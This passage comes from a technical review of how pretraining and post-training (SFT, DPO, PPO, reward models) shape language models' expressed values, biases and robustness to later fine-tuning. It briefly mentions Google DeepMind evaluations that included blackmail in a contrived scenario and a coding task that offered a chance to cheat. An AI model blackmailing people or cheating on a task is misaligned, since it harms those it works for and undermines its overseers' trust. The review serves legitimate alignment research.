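Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for systematic differences between model families. They started with exhaustive token search, a method that gives a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scores every token in the vocabulary as the answer, and ranks the results. The search therefore always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. An earlier study had used it to compare two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma ranked versions of "Love" first, while the one built on Llama ranked versions of "Freedom" first.

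The new study covered ten public reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. Six were built on Llama 3 models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, and four on Gemma 2 models, three with 27 billion parameters and one with 2 billion. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computation, they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to classify language by the values it expresses. One dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

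For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) were 0.40 to 0.43, which the paper calls medium. In a wider search of the vocabulary, both groups favored communion words over agency words, but the Llama-based models did so by less. The ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

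The second dictionary covers five moral themes. As answers to the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family also ranked the words higher as answers to the question about the worst thing, so its reward models may simply favour those words whatever the question. The results for agency, communion and care are better evidence about values because they reversed with the question.

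### Tracing the difference to the base models

The ten public reward models differed in size and training method as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues next examined the language models they were built on. They calculated the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each of 82 nouns as an answer to the same questions. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split, with Llama favouring agency words for the best thing and communion words for the worst. The pretrained versions showed it too, which means the difference existed before Meta and Google taught the models to act as assistants. The experiment can't identify which documents caused it.

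A second test treats the difference between the two language models as a reward. DPO already uses $\beta$ times the log ratio between a policy and its reference as a reward, and the algebra works for any two models that give every answer some probability, even when neither one came from the other. One can therefore ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama:

$$r_{G\to L}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_L(y\mid x)}{\pi_G(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

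Here $\pi_G$ and $\pi_L$ are Gemma's and Llama's probabilities, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. If Llama answers "Freedom" 40% of the time and Gemma 10% of the time, the log ratio is 1.39.

The raw ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose Llama gives some meaningless token a probability of one in 100 million and Gemma gives it one in a trillion. The log ratio is then 9.2, far above the figure for "Freedom", although neither model would ever write the token. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

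$$s(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\pi_L(y\mid x)+\pi_G(y\mid x)\big)\,\log\frac{\pi_L(y\mid x)}{\pi_G(y\mid x)}$$

In the example, "Freedom" now scores 0.35 and the meaningless token scores almost zero. To check the measure, the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and those ten words scored highest.

Among the 85,517 tokens that both vocabularies contain, "Freedom" had the highest score for the question about the greatest thing. "Love" had the second lowest, after a pair of asterisks used for bold type. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally grew with model size. These preferences may be stronger in larger models, or larger models may concentrate more probability on a single answer, which would also raise the score.

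A reward model no longer predicts the next token, so these probabilities don't directly produce its scores. The difference must persist through preference training in the network's internal representations, but nobody has yet shown how.

### How much preference data removes the difference

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference data and settings for both. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps.

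The gap in agency and communion was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints and levelled off about a third of the way through training, without closing. The two models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of words such as "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy".

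The final gap shrank as the number of comparisons from a second dataset grew from 13,000 to 106,000. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than Stiennon and colleagues released for their summarisation work. The choice between the two datasets made little difference.

The figure of 100,000 does not hold for every base model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its distance from the others did not shrink during training, leaving a clear gap at 106,000 pairs. The figure may also depend on the training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA might therefore preserve more of the base model than full training would.

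Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method keeps the layer that predicts the next token and adds a term to the loss so that the network can still generate text. This probably keeps the internal representations, and any bias in them, close to those of the base model. Christian and colleagues did not train a version without the added term on the same data, so this explanation is untested.

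### Pretraining a reward model for its task

Developers could instead give the reward model a separate pretraining stage. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tried an early form, called preference model pretraining. After ordinary language-model pretraining, the model was trained on one set of comparisons and then fine-tuned on those for the final task. With the comparison loss alone, the extra stage helped when the final task had few examples but hurt when it had more. Adding a next-token loss on the better answer in each pair made the stage consistently useful. Training with only the comparison loss may have damaged some general language ability that the reward model needed.

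Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, carried out such a stage on a far larger scale, with a method they call POLAR. It needs no human labels:

1. Take the opening of a document, or sometimes an instruction, as the prompt $x$.
2. Have one language model write two continuations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and have a different model write a third, $b$.
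3. Train the reward model to give a higher score to the two texts by the same author than to a mixed pair.

The loss has the same form as ordinary reward-model training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,a_1,a_2)-r_\phi(x,a_1,b)\big)\Big]$$

The reward model learns to judge how similar the sources of two answers are. Its training text totalled 3.6 trillion tokens from 184 language models and checkpoints. For the 7-billion-parameter version, this stage took about 160,000 GPU-hours, in addition to the pretraining of the InternLM2.5 model it started from.

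People then ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. Given the best answer as a reference, the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, the reward model compares the policy's answer with a reference answer from a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1.

Dou and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without the extra pretraining. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on human preferences and how an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on its rewards scored on average across 20 benchmarks. The policy scored 56.5 before reinforcement learning.

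| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, with extra pretraining | 74.0% | 62.6 |
| 1.8 billion, without it | 72.6% | 59.5 |
| 7 billion, with extra pretraining | 76.3% | 63.2 |
| 7 billion, without it | 76.5% | 60.8 |

Reward models with and without the extra pretraining scored almost the same on the preference test, but leaving it out cut the policy's improvement by about half with the smaller reward model and by over a third with the larger one. A preference test uses a fixed set of answers, so it can miss over-optimisation during reinforcement learning. The differences that Ahrabian and colleagues measured on RewardBench may therefore be a poor guide to which base model would train the best policy.

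The reference answers limit what one can conclude about ordinary reward models. In one example, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence with the right number. A candidate identical to the reference scores 0.7, a wrong answer in the same words scores −9.5, and a correct answer that counts the letters first scores −6.5. The correct answer with working scores closer to the wrong answer than to the reference, so the reward partly measures resemblance to the reference. However, imitation alone does not explain the gains, because supervised fine-tuning on the same reference answers left the policy's average at 56.4.

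### From the reward model to the policy

Christian and colleagues did not train any policies, so their study doesn't show how much an inherited bias changes the answers that users see. Most of their results are rankings, which don't show how large the differences in reward are. The size of a difference matters because, in the exact solution with $\beta=0.5$, scoring 0.1 points higher than another answer raises an answer's relative odds by about a fifth, while scoring one point higher multiplies them by 7.4.

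A base model's bias may also affect the result twice if both the policy and the reward model are built on it, as they were in the work of Stiennon and colleagues. Suppose a policy prefers "Freedom" to "Love" by two to one before tuning. A reward model that scores "Freedom" half a point higher would raise these odds to 5.4 to one, while one that scores "Love" half a point higher would lower them to 0.7 to one. Choosing a reward model from another family could therefore offset a policy's bias, but it could just as easily add a new one.

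Patterns in how reward models score single words may not hold for full answers. The earlier study of exhaustive token search found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, but a normal reply is hundreds of tokens long, and its accuracy, tone and length all affect the score. A reward model's preference for "Freedom" as a one-word answer might have little effect on how it scores advice about a job offer.

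Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, measured values in policies during preference training. They started from the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model with SFT and then either DPO or PPO, using one of two preference datasets, for eight combinations. In the test, someone asks for an opinion on, say, a cake they have baked. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion as one to five stars, and the model chooses among eight replies, such as "not amazing". The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the model puts on being informative, on being kind, and on how the speaker comes across.

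With both datasets and both training methods, Qwen put more weight than Llama on being informative and less on how the speaker comes across. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset shifted these weights, but the two models did not converge.

Every PPO run used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so these lasting differences did not come from reward models with different biases. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3, yet Qwen remained distinct from Llama while ArmoRM scored its answers, which shows that the effects of the policy's own starting point persisted. Both policies began as chat models, so that starting point includes values set during SFT as well as pretraining. Training lasted only one pass through the data, and a longer run might have brought the two policies closer.

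One measurement did converge, namely how far the speaker wants to come across as informative rather than kind. On this scale, where 1 means purely informative, PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to about 0.7, while DPO left Qwen close to 1. A shared reward model could have caused this convergence, but so could other differences between PPO and DPO.

A direct test would train a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same comparisons, then use each to tune both a Llama policy and a Gemma policy. If full-length answers from the same starting policy expressed different values depending on which reward model was used to tune it, the bias would have passed through the reward.

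## Measurements of behaviour during and after fine-tuning

Comparing finished models can reveal a difference without showing when it arose. Researchers can investigate the timing by saving checkpoints during post-training and testing each one, or by training a finished model further and seeing which of its behaviours survive. Neither method needs a new pretraining run, though some researchers also test pretraining checkpoints that a developer has released. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, in its study of models' tendency to go along with what users say.

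### Stances during supervised fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models expressed during post-training. They took 550 questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 92%.

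Let $v_t(s, T)$ be the average probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at checkpoint $t$. The drift magnitude is the change over a stage of training that starts at $t$ and ends at $t'$:

$$M_s = v_{t'}(s,T) - v_t(s,T)$$

The drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value.

Stances changed early in SFT, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training on WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training on Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers, raised its neutral stance by only 0.01 and its support for immigration by 0.15.

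Developers use WildChat and Alpaca to teach instruction following, but the models also picked up the opinions in the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals, so some of the apparent neutrality comes from declining to answer.

SFT can also exaggerate an imbalance of opinion in its data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three base models on survey questions and varied the share of answers typical of one group, such as Democrats, rather than another. When the models answered directly, their answers to questions covered in training were more lopsided than the data, but when they reasoned in writing first, their answers roughly matched the data's proportions.

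### Why preference training changed less

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their SFT models on two standard preference datasets, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference policy. Stances mostly moved less than they had during SFT, but some changes were still sizeable. Among the three topics reported for one dataset, support for climate action rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO.

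The team's explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs express nearly the same values and differ in tone, length or style, so the labels contain little information about which stance to take. To test this, the team had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supportive answer as preferred in one set of runs and the opposing answer as preferred in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the Llama model that had been trained on WildChat.

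| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

DPO can clearly override the stances a model learned in SFT when the two responses in each preference pair express different values. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO mainly amplifies stances the SFT model already favours and moves only partway towards others. Their results for these two topics hardly support this, since DPO moved the model about as far in either direction, though the description fits SimPO better.

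They attribute PPO's smaller changes to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger changes. But they also ran PPO and SimPO at one twentieth of DPO's learning rate, so smaller steps could account for some of the difference between the algorithms.

PPO sometimes changed stances too. After SFT on Alpaca, rewarding opposing answers raised opposition to immigration by 0.37. The paper prints identical magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models here, so at least one set must be a mistake. Coverage could explain why the starting dataset matters, since a model that learned from WildChat to stay neutral would rarely produce an opposing answer for PPO to reinforce.

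Liu, Xu and colleagues also used training data with clearly contrasting opinions, and found that the results still depended on the training method. They first trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer one party's answers to different degrees. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix removed the preference, however strong it was. DPO on balanced data barely changed the preference, and removing a strong one required data in which a clear majority of the answers came from the other party. With reinforcement learning, no mix of data restored balance in some models, possibly because their sampled answers agreed too closely to provide a training signal.

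Results from the Olmo models support the idea that the content of preference pairs determines what preference training changes. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct for a bias towards harmless options. In plain text, the bias stayed level from the base model through SFT, rose sharply at DPO, and did not change during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through the same sequence of stages but did not acquire the bias. Its preference pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's pairs compared chat answers.

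Other traits change little after SFT. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the stereotype score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was 0.591 after SFT, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A score of 0.5 means no preference for stereotyped sentences.

### SFT in a production model

SFT also matters beyond small open models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models. The SFT-only and released versions behaved similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, a coding task that offered a chance to cheat, and 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other model families or later versions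 of Gemini.

The comparison shows that the stages after SFT changed these measures little. It does not separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, and the researchers attribute the behaviour to the two combined. If the traits came simply from bad examples in the SFT data, removing those examples should remove the traits. A follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examined include negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived scenario.

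One possible reason is that training examples can pass on a trait that doesn't appear in them. Liu, Xu and colleagues had models with opposite political, educational or religious leanings answer ordinary maths, knowledge and common-sense questions, then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. In every combination tested, the smaller models picked up the leanings of the models that wrote the answers. A filter for opinions would remove little from such data.

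### Elasticity

Bhatia and colleagues left the question of how much pretraining contributed to their result to future work. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied pretraining's influence by examining what happens when training continues. They propose that a model behaves like an elastic material, in that it tends to return to the distribution it learned in pretraining.

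The argument treats a language model as a compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be a large dataset such as the pretraining text, $\mathcal{D}_2$ a small one such as the alignment data, and $\mathcal{D}_3$ a still smaller set of new training data. Write $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for normalised measures of how well the model compresses the first two. With $k = |\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$ very large and $l = |\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$ very small, the theorem states that

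$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, new data changes the model's fit to the alignment set on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the softer spring further, and a dataset's size acts as its stiffness:

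$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta D_{\text{KL},1} \;\propto\; |\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta D_{\text{KL},2}$$

Here $\Delta D_{\text{KL},i}$ is the change in the KL divergence between the model and dataset $i$.

The proof represents text as branching sequences of zeros and ones, and assumes that larger models capture more levels of the branching. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. The most questionable step is treating the model as if it had learned all three datasets as one mixture. Real training is sequential, and recent data strongly influences behaviour. Otherwise, about 256,000 WildChat examples could hardly have changed the stances of a model pretrained on trillions of tokens.

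Ji and colleagues also interpret a rising $\gamma$ as a worse fit, but they define $\gamma$ as a constant minus the compressed length, so a rise should mean a better fit. The theorem therefore better supports a claim about which fit changes more than the claim that new data damages both.

### Resistance and rebound

In experiments that do not depend on the theorem, Ji and colleagues tested for resistance by fine-tuning Llama models on three datasets and saving three checkpoints in each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones (forwards) and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, the loss between the first two checkpoints was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards, though in one other comparison the gap was only 0.0002. The loss also depends on how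 predictable the target answers are, so the same pattern would appear without any pull towards pretraining if earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

The rebound experiment trained models on one behaviour and then on its opposite. In one version, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on fewer negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews scored higher for positivity at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then slowed, as one would expect if the models were approaching their pretrained behaviour. Training for safe dialogue produced a similar pattern.

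The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). As in the overtraining experiments, the learning rate may have mattered as well as the amount of text. A more fragile model, of the kind Springer and colleagues described, would also change faster under any fine-tuning, whether or not it was elastic. Tice and colleagues looked for elasticity in their own models and did not find it.

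Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that does not need a special pull from pretraining. An SFT update raises the probability of the example's tokens and lowers the probabilities the model currently assigns. Suppose the model gives a wanted kind of answer with probability $p$ and an unwanted kind otherwise. In a simplified case, the part of the update that comes from the model's own predictions pushes the wanted share in proportion to

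$$R = -p\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p)\sum_i b_i^2$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities of next token $i$ among wanted and unwanted answers. If $p=0.9$ and both sums are 0.5, $R$ is −0.40, a push away from the wanted behaviour. If $p=0.1$, it is +0.40, so a badly behaved model is just as easy to reverse. More varied answers weaken the push. With $p=0.9$ and the first sum reduced to 0.1, $R$ is only −0.04.

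Their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B fit these predictions. Behaviour reverted quickly whether the first round of training had improved or worsened it, and regardless of how long that round lasted. Models whose safety training used narrow, repetitive answers lost the behaviour faster than models trained on varied ones.

Reverted models had also not fully returned to their original state. When the team repeated the first round of training, models that had originally trained for longer relearned the behaviour faster, even when they started from matched scores. A pull towards pretraining alone would not explain this difference. The theory covers only SFT on limited data, so how it extends to DPO or RLHF is an open question.

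### Introducing post-training data earlier

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether how well training lasts depends on when a model sees the examples, and not only on how many there are. They pretrained models on web text, post-trained them on text about music or on instructions, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. Some models also saw part or all of the post-training data during pretraining, with each example appearing at most once. Most experiments used models with 135 million parameters and about 10 billion pretraining tokens, and some were repeated with 1 billion parameters.

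In the first test, each model was post-trained on the music data until it stopped improving. The models then had nearly equal losses on music, regardless of how much of that data they had seen in pretraining. A difference appeared only after they were fine-tuned on chemistry, when the models that had seen more music data in pretraining had forgotten less of it.

Those models had also seen more music text in total, so the team ran a second test in which each model saw every music example exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Moving examples into pretraining raised the loss on music right after post-training but lowered it after the chemistry stage, so timing has an effect separate from the amount of data. A developer who wants low loss at both points would do best to split the data between pretraining and post-training.

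Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear network like the one that Springer and colleagues used, which learns strong features first. If a feature that matters only for the post-training data has strength $\beta$, and that data makes up a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining mix, the feature's effective strength during pretraining is $\alpha\beta$. The network learns the feature only if this effective strength is above a threshold. Otherwise the feature stays at zero, and in this type of network later training cannot move it from zero. Post-training then has to alter features that other tasks share, and the next round of fine-tuning overwrites them.

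A feature with strength 50 would have an effective strength of 0.5 when its data makes up 1% of the mix, so a small share can be enough. The strict version of this account is too strong, because real networks can learn new features after pretraining. But the account does predict the experimental finding that post-training did less damage to the model's fit to ordinary web text when some of the post-training data had appeared earlier.

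Mixing 1% of general text into post-training added to the benefit, though it helped retention less in the larger model. Using dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) during post-training also added to the benefit. All these results are losses on held-out text. The final stage was always SFT, so Feng and colleagues did not test whether early exposure protects a behaviour from preference training or reinforcement learning.

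### Expressed values and resistance to change

The claims that SFT sets a model's values and that pretraining persists mostly concern different quantities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bhatia et al. measured the stances a model expresses at a given point in training. Ji et al. and Feng et al. measured how easily later training changes what a model has learned. A short round of SFT can give a model a new stance that another short round can remove.

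Liu, Xu and colleagues measured both quantities in the same models. The table covers versions of Llama 3.1 8B that favoured Democratic answers after three stages of post-training, grouped by their preference after the first stage. It shows how many of their Democratic answers switched to the Republican answer under two kinds of pressure.

| Preference after the first stage | Switched after a contrary instruction in the prompt | Switched after further fine-tuning |
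|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Republican | 6% | 83% |

All three groups would look Democratic in an ordinary survey. Models that had begun as Republican were the hardest to sway with a prompt and by far the easiest to change back with more training. The groups may also differ in how strongly they favoured Democratic answers. After only two stages, the results of further fine-tuning varied much less, from 26% to 37%. All the stages were post-training, so the experiment shows that a model's history affects its stability but does not measure the effect of pretraining.

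This does not resolve all of the disagreement, because pretraining can also shape what a model expresses after SFT. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped instruction datasets between pretrained models and measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. The patterns of bias depended mainly on the pretrained model, and the instruction data had little effect. Reward models also inherited differences in values from their base models, and the alignment prior partly survived SFT and DPO.

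The difference may come from what the fine-tuning data covers. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers on contested topics, which give the model stances to copy. The model probably learns much less from instruction examples about how to weigh a misleading comparison, so more of its pretrained habit would remain.

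## Experiments that compare offline and online training on the same preferences

Comparisons of DPO with PPO often change several things at once. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, ran PPO at one twentieth of DPO's learning rate. To isolate the effect of online training, researchers have to keep the preference data, the loss and the optimiser the same and change only where the answers come from.

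Most of these experiments use no new human preference labels during training. In online training, a reward model trained on the stored pairs labels the policy's samples, so both methods learn about people's preferences only from those pairs. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that passing the pairs through a reward model can lose information about those preferences but can't add any. It is therefore puzzling that sampling from the current policy should help.

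*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, online training has no advantage over offline training on the same preferences. As in the derivation of DPO, a reward model and its optimal policy give every stored comparison the same probability, so the reward model that fits the pairs best corresponds to the policy that fits them best. If reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, RLHF and DPO end at the same policy, whatever the amount or coverage of the data. In practice online training usually does better, so at least one of these conditions must fail.

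### One loss with stored and fresh answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, set up the comparison that later work builds on. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO. With $s_\theta$ as the same score as in the DPO loss, IPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

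DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead grows, while IPO's is lowest when the lead is one half. The loss works with pairs from any source. The offline runs used pairs from a stored dataset, and the online runs used pairs of fresh samples from the current policy.

People can't label every sample from a changing policy, so the experiment instead used a preference model with 11 billion parameters, trained on the original human labels. This model was used to relabel the stored pairs before training and to evaluate the policies afterwards. Both offline and online training used the relabelled pairs. The policy had 770 million parameters, as did the separate preference model used for online training. The experiment covered Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers.

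Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model rather than at equal computing power, because online training takes more computing power. With both kinds of training, the win rate first rose as the divergence grew and then fell. At a given divergence the online policies were generally better, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets, though by less for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, since the team tried many settings for them and only one for the online runs.

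The rise and fall is the over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues had found. The smaller preference model did become less accurate as the online policy moved away from the stored data. Offline training has no separate preference model, but a policy's answers can still get worse as it fits a finite set of pairs more closely.

### Five explanations and their tests

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it covers a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run. Training a new policy on those pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because every update is the same. When they shuffled the pairs, a policy trained on the same answers was little better than one trained on the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. So on most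 of the datasets, it mattered that the policy trained on answers while it was still likely to write them.

Another possibility is that the stored answers are too poor. The team replaced them with pairs generated by the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the large preference model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. This contradicts the usual theory, which predicts an improvement on whichever policy generated the data. The theory assumes that the data cover all possible answers, but a strong policy produces only a narrow range of them.

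Online policies wrote better answers than offline policies but were worse at classifying which answer in a pair was preferred. A policy trained with IPO or DPO can act as a judge by giving one answer a higher score than another. Offline policies reached about 60% to 70% accuracy on the stored pairs, while online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. In all the runs, the preferred answers in the stored data became less likely during training, and the fall was steepest offline. A policy can rank a pair correctly by making both answers less likely, as long as it lowers the rejected one more, but this does little to determine what it writes instead.

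To test whether the gap came from losses that contrast two answers, Tang and colleagues also trained models only to imitate the better answer in each pair. Online training still did better, again except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as fresh ones, so the wider range of answers does seem to explain the gap in this case.

Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, did not close the gap either. It shrank slowly as the policies grew, though faster with the shuffled pairs than with the ordinary stored pairs. The policies were old T5 models, and the evaluation used prompts from the training sets, so the experiment can't show what the gap would be in current models or on new prompts.

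### Stored answers close to the starting model

One property of the stored data did make a clear difference. The team built three sets of pairs using the SFT model, an online policy after 800 steps, and the same policy after 4,000 steps:

- SFT model against 800 steps
- 800 steps against 4,000 steps
- 4,000 steps against 4,000 steps

Only the set with an answer from the SFT model gave good results. The 800-against-4,000 set also pairs answers from two policies of different quality, but this difference did not help when neither answer was close to what the starting model would write. Early in training, pairs that include the model's own answers are much like those from an online run.

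The original stored pairs were about as good as the best new set. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the SFT model on both answers in every pair, so its samples already resembled the stored data. Their setup therefore kept the data and the starting model close together, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for DPO, but offline training still did not reach the online level.

Olmo 3 is a partial counterexample because it improved through DPO on pairs written by two Qwen models. Answers from other models can evidently help when the contrast between the paired answers is useful, but the result doesn't show whether Olmo's own answers would have helped more.

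### Judging and generating

Swamy and colleagues removed more of the differences between offline and online training. They trained small open models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss in both conditions. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same pairs. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest became a new pair.

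GPT-4o preferred the online policies to the offline ones after the same number of updates. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the stored pairs did. The policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before each round, so this was a weaker form of online training than the constant sampling in the IPO experiments.

One explanation, from coverage theory, is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference on answers missing from the data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they still found a gap when both conditions used the same regularisation. They also considered whether extra samples make optimisation easier without adding information, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed the result.

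They prefer the explanation that judging an answer can be easier to learn than writing one. In a maze, someone can learn from a few examples that a successful route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, if the reward is simple, a network may learn it from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO has to use the same comparisons to find the right policy among all policies.

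The two tasks differ even when the networks are the same size, because a reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy has to choose one token at a time. With $\beta=1$ and no preference for a reference policy, the ideal score for the next token $a$ after a partial answer $h$ is

$$Q(h,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } h,a} e^{r(x,y)}$$

The sum covers every way the answer could continue. Suppose one opening word has four endings with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 2, and another has four endings with reward 1 each. Their scores are 2.34 and 2.39, so the policy should slightly favour the second word, even though the best single answer starts with the first. The reward model never has to compute these scores.

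Several results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best of many summaries as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly easy. If the account is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. When Swamy and colleagues limited the summaries to two words, an online round added at most about one point to the win rate. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with one human summary, so a judge can't compute it without knowing that summary.

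Neither test is decisive. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so stored data would cover them better, and coverage theory predicts the same result. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have learned to imitate the metric poorly, which would make online training useless under any explanation. The account also predicts that the gap should eventually vanish with enough preference data. The gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew, which Swamy and colleagues take to mean that even the full dataset was far too small.

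### A challenge from graph problems

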